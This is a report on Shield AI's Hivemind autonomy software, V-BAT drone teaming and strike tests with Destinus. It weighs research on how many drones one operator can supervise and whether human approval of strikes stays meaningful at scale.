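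Hivemind flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation on October 26, 2026, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft also practiced tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. The flight is good evidence that the software can coordinate several jets, but not that Shield AI has a working team of V-BATs.

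The V-BAT took on a new role as a scout for drones that other companies build. In September 2025 Shield AI began testing it in Ukraine with a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. The V-BAT passes targeting data to the munition. Rozouvan reported in *DSEI 2025* (2025) that the company had donated four V-BATs to a Ukrainian unit for this work and expected the pairing to be operational before the end of the year. Shield AI later wrote in a case study, *Powered by Hivemind*, that Hivemind was steering one-way attack drones in Ukraine without GPS or communications, but it did not confirm there that a V-BAT was finding their targets.

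More is known about the three phases of tests with Destinus, a European maker of strike drones and missiles. In the first phase, in Spain, engineers put Hivemind on Destinus's Hornet drone in less than two months. They began by flying basic circuits and went on to flights in which the software had to keep the drone inside some zones and out of others.

The second phase was the Oklahoma test reported in June 2026, in which one V-BAT flew with several Hornets. Engineers fitted new radios so that the aircraft could exchange data. An operator chose the targets, and Hivemind timed the Hornets' flights so that they could approach from several directions at once. During the flight, a Hornet received a new target location through the V-BAT and planned a new low route to it, without anyone having to redraw the route by hand. The new route followed the terrain and took account of threats that appeared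 on the way.

Defence Blog described the V-BAT as a radio relay "rather than" a reconnaissance aircraft, while Shield AI wrote that it did both jobs. The two accounts are compatible if the V-BAT relayed target updates from another source. Shield AI did not describe the V-BAT finding a target with its own camera, which would have been a harder test and closer to what the aircraft does in Ukraine.

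The third phase took place in Segovia, Spain, and covered a full strike mission, from planning on the ground to a final dive on an operator's command. Shield AI (2026) did not mention a V-BAT flying in this phase. The Hornet stood in for the Ruta, a low-cost jet-powered cruise missile that Destinus also makes.

A mixed team is a different product from the V-BAT Teams launched in 2023, which was supposed to let a growing number of identical aircraft share one job. With the Hornets, a single V-BAT supports aircraft built to strike, so Shield AI can sell teaming without first getting 8 or 16 V-BATs to work together. Mixed teams also fit the company's revenue goals. Hivemind brought in about 30 percent of revenue in the year to March 2025, and Mathews reported a goal of half by 2028, which depends on putting the software on other manufacturers' aircraft. Investors seem to approve, as the company's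 valuation reached $28.8 billion in November 2026, more than double the figure in March, according to *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The next planned step is to fly a V-BAT with several Ruta missiles in Ukraine. Shield AI said in June 2026 that this evaluation would focus on repeatability, reliability and how well the system fits with operators' existing controls. No results were public by early December.

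## Can one person supervise many aircraft?

Shield AI advertises V-BAT Teams with the formula "1 x Operator, N x V-BATs" and gives no upper limit for N. It says the product can scale to hundreds or even thousands of aircraft, all directed from the same briefcase-sized ground station. Brandon Tseng suggested in an interview with The War Zone that one person might command ten thousand. No more than three V-BATs are publicly known to have flown as a team, so the claims about larger teams are forecasts.

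The forecast depends on the operator's job changing from pilot to mission manager. Brian Marchini told Rose that a pilot sends one aircraft to look at one point on the ground after another, while a mission manager gives the whole team an area to search. Each of the pilot's commands keeps one aircraft busy for a few minutes, while a search command could keep several busy for hours.

Marchini called human factors "one of the biggest challenges" in developing the product, because operators were used to being closely involved in every part of a flight. Shield AI has not published measurements of operators' workload with V-BAT Teams, or of how many aircraft they could handle before they began to miss things. Shield AI (2026) also promised less work for operators when it announced its production contract for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but again gave no figures.

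Under US civil rules, a person needs a waiver to pilot more than one small drone at a time, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations. The rule does not apply to the armed forces, but it reflects how much attention direct control requires.

### Estimating the limit

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The simple form is:

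fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The extra one is the robot that the person is helping while the others work alone.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that this gives too high a number, because aircraft often have to wait for help. The operator may be busy with another aircraft, or may not have noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the divisor:

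fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. The simple formula gives 180/30 + 1, or seven aircraft. If each drone also waits 30 seconds for the operator, the result is 180/60 + 1, or four aircraft.

Even without any waiting, seven aircraft would be too many to plan for in this example, because seven that each need 30 seconds in every 210 would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five aircraft would take up 71 percent of the operator's time and four would take up 57 percent, so a 70 percent limit also gives a maximum of four.

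Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in a simulation where one person supervised four drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew their routes by themselves, while the operator changed plans and gave the orders to arm and fire. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators did not realize that an aircraft needed attention. In a highly automated version, where the operator handled only exceptions, the reduction was still 36 percent.

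The formula also uses averages, but problems often come at once because one cause can affect several aircraft. If a jammer disrupts four aircraft together and each needs 30 seconds of help, the last one waits 90 seconds. At 80 km/h, it flies 2 km in that time. With seven aircraft, the last waits three minutes and flies 4 km. This is a normal case to prepare for, even though the operator's average workload over the hour may look comfortable.

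Aircraft also wait longer for attention as their operator gets busier. In *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that the busiest operators took longest to turn to a vehicle that needed them. Their simulation matched the experimental data better once they included this effect. Adding an aircraft can therefore delay the operator's response to all the others.

Shield AI's best reply is that the formula treats each aircraft as a separate job, while a V-BAT team takes one order as a group. This is a good point about planned work but a weaker one about faults, because a sensor failure on one aircraft still interrupts the operator, and a thousand aircraft have a thousand times as many sensors that can fail.

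If each interruption takes two minutes and the operator should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the operator can handle 21 interruptions an hour. With 1,000 aircraft in the air, each could interrupt the operator only about once every 48 hours, or once every four 12-hour flights. With 10,000, it would be about once every 40 flights. Tseng's figure is possible only if the aircraft almost never need a person, or if the operator can safely ignore most of their problems.

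Making the aircraft more independent could also add to the supervisor's work because, as Olsen and Goodrich pointed out, a robot that works alone for longer may need instructions that take longer to write. They also noted that people who do not trust a robot step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time however capable the robot is.

### Evidence from large swarms

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA program in which two teams of contractors built swarms of small drones and ground robots for missions in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two "swarm commanders" from one team during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They answered the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with "Yes!"

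Each commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, and sent groups of vehicles on ready-made tasks such as surveying a building. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 percent, reached the overload level. The share was 16 percent in the first 35 minutes of one shift, when important visitors were watching and the commander had 91 physical vehicles to deploy as fast as possible. The longest overload came later in that shift and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. That is tolerable while drones survey buildings, but it is a long time if one of them needs a decision about a weapon.

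The number of vehicles did not predict overload well. The highest overload rate for a whole shift was 9 percent, on a rainy day when the commander was indoors with only 26 simulated vehicles. The commanders blamed manual work, such as choosing vehicles one by one or placing a waypoint within two feet of a target. Conversations with teammates also added to the load.

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared the ready-made tasks to the plays a quarterback calls. Workload rose while the commander was adjusting a play, then fell once the vehicles had received it. This supports Shield AI's view that the type of command matters more than the number of aircraft.

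The study supports the full claim less strongly, because both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Although one person commanded the swarm, others changed batteries, watched for safety problems and managed the vehicles. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual workload, probably a large part of the job, using an average from a model of one person supervising one drone.

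The swarm's targets were also easy to recognize, because they were printed tags that a simple camera program could read. A V-BAT looking for a camouflaged missile launcher would produce doubtful detections that somebody would have to check. Adams and colleagues expected that such errors could add to the commander's workload.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the work of the other OFFSET team, which aimed to show that a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in the same exercise. Another DARPA program, CODE, tested conditions closer to those Shield AI advertises. According to *GURU*, one commander in CODE supervised several cooperating aircraft, in trials that included flying without GPS or communications.

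*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, from 2026, covers two smaller studies in which 34 people in total monitored simulated swarms that changed in size. Small changes hardly affected their performance. People who went from a larger swarm to a slightly smaller one still felt about as burdened as before, while a large change seemed to make people judge their workload afresh. If this holds for real operators, taking one or two aircraft away from an overloaded person may bring little relief.

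Language models could simplify the commands further. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one instruction in ordinary language into a mission for up to five drones. Its developers measured how long the missions took but tested it without human participants, so the effect on operators is unknown.

### Overload, misplaced trust and lost awareness

Designers can reduce overload by relieving the operator of small tasks. In OFFSET, a drone with a low battery could call its own replacement, so the commander did not have to arrange the swap. A second operator also helps. On the largest shift, with 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, two commanders split the town, and the one whose workload Adams and colleagues measured never reached overload.

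Researchers at Oregon State University are also working on robots that use wearable sensors to measure a person's workload and adapt to it. An overloaded operator might then get fewer requests, or the software might take over some decisions. It seems reasonable for the software to take over a search route, but letting it decide to fire because the operator is too busy would defeat the purpose of having an operator.

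Too little work can also be harmful. According to *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), people with very little to do become less alert and drop "out of the loop", so they are slow to react when something goes wrong. Software that rarely needs help makes this more likely. One remedy is to give the operator regular, useful tasks, but this uses some of the attention that automation was supposed to save.

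Misplaced trust is harder to fix because it often looks like skill. Marchini turned away from the controls only after weeks of testing, but a new operator might copy the habit without that experience, or keep it after a software update changes how the aircraft behaves. Operators need to see when the software is uncertain, and to practice with failures as well as successes. Showing a confidence level for every detection would help, but Adams and colleagues warned that it could add work.

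Commanders are sometimes right to distrust automation. One OFFSET commander found that the automatic assignment system mixed real drones with simulated ones. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area.

Situational awareness means seeing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *FleetScape* (2026) attributes part of the loss of this awareness to displays that split a fleet between camera feeds, maps and panels of numbers. It proposes a mixed-reality "sandtable" that shows the aircraft together on a three-dimensional model of the area. Shield AI prefers to show less, arguing that commanders need the right information at the right time. Adams made a similar argument for removing clutter. Both are probably right about searches, but the software that filters the display also determines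 which mistakes the operator can notice.

A display doesn't help if its data are old. During one communications failure in OFFSET, the vehicles' position data were at least half a minute late. The team kept issuing tasks anyway, which the commander later described as "flying blind".

### Approving a strike

An operator supervising a search can usually accept some mistakes, because a team that searches the wrong valley loses time but can go back. An operator approving a strike has to establish what the target is, whether civilians are nearby and whether the attack is lawful, and cannot undo the decision.

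In the earlier example, each interaction took 30 seconds. If the operator instead needs five minutes to examine a possible target, the simple fan-out formula gives 180/300 + 1, or 1.6 aircraft. One person might supervise a large search team but be able to handle strike decisions for only one aircraft at a time.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every strike. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if a person supervises it and can stop it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A weapon that engages only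 targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and generally does not need this approval.

Tseng's public position is stricter than the directive, which does not rule out fully autonomous weapons. Speaking to TechCrunch in 2024, he predicted that the United States would never have such weapons, in which an algorithm makes the final decision to kill, because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted them.

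Tseng was less precise when The War Zone asked whether humans were in the loop when weapons were involved. He replied that there was "absolutely" a ground control station. Somebody could give an order from a ground station, but that doesn't mean the aircraft must wait for one. His example was Marchini's briefing, which illustrates well how little attention a search may need but is a poor example of human control over weapons.

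### Deterrence and nominal approval

Tseng argued that large drone teams would prevent wars, and would save lives if deterrence failed. An enemy that knows drones are constantly tracking its forces would find it hard to move them, and so might not attack. Cheap aircraft could also go first against air defenses and use up their expensive missiles. Tseng added that the military cannot train enough pilots for the number of drones it wants.

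The argument about saving crews is convincing where a V-BAT replaces a crewed aircraft on a dangerous mission. But a single V-BAT already has nobody on board, so flying several as a team mainly saves operators' time. The argument about deterrence is harder to judge, because no country is known to have fielded such a team. Human Rights Watch has argued that lower risk to a country's own soldiers could make its leaders more willing to go to war.

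*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and enough supervision for a person to intervene in time.

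Human approval could become nominal at the scale Shield AI describes. The company lists coverage of 30,000 square miles around the clock and 1,000 targets among the requirements for deterrence. If a team of drones found all those targets in one day, checking each for two minutes would take more than 33 hours. A single operator working all 24 hours would have 86 seconds per target, and would probably start accepting the software's suggestions without checking them.

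An armed force could avoid this by having one person supervise the search and others decide on strikes. The V-BAT's planned role of passing targets to long-range weapons would fit that arrangement. The arrangement would still need many people, so the reduction in operators would be smaller than "1 x Operator" suggests.

### The Destinus flights and lost communications

The tests with Destinus's Hornet drones offer some evidence for Shield AI's side. Shield AI wrote that the operator kept the decision to engage, and that in the last phase the Hornet made its final dive "on operator command". If its account is accurate, a person decided to make the attack and the software flew it.

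The company described this as "human-on-the-loop" authority, but a drone that must wait for a command before it dives has a human in the loop. If a future version had a human only on the loop for the strike, the drone could attack unless somebody stopped it, and the Pentagon would class it as autonomous under Directive 3000.09. That directive binds only the US Defense Department, not Destinus or Ukraine.

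The flights do not resolve the critics' main objection. Shield AI has not disclosed how many strike decisions the operator made, how long each took, what the operator could see or whether the operator ever refused a strike. The flights also involved only a few drones and agreed targets on a test range, so they did little to test the operator's judgment.

They also relied on working radio links, at least when the operator gave the command to dive. Yet Christian Gutierrez, who leads Hivemind at Shield AI, said in the same announcement that autonomous systems must be able to act where command and control is "degraded or denied". These two promises can be compatible. A commander who launches an ordinary cruise missile also chooses the target first and may then lose contact with the missile. Approval before launch is a real human decision, but it becomes less reliable as the flight goes on, because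 civilians may arrive or the target may leave.

A drone that loses its link could turn back, which would keep the operator's authority but let an enemy stop the attack by jamming. It could continue to the approved target without updates on what had changed. Or it could look for a new target, but then the software would make the choice that Tseng says belongs to people. Jamming would also prevent in-flight corrections like the one a Hornet received in the Oklahoma test.

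Shield AI says Hivemind flies attack missions in Ukraine without communications. On those flights, nobody can approve the final dive as it happens. An operator may have selected the target before launch, but the company has not explained what the software is allowed to do if the target has moved or looks different when the drone arrives.
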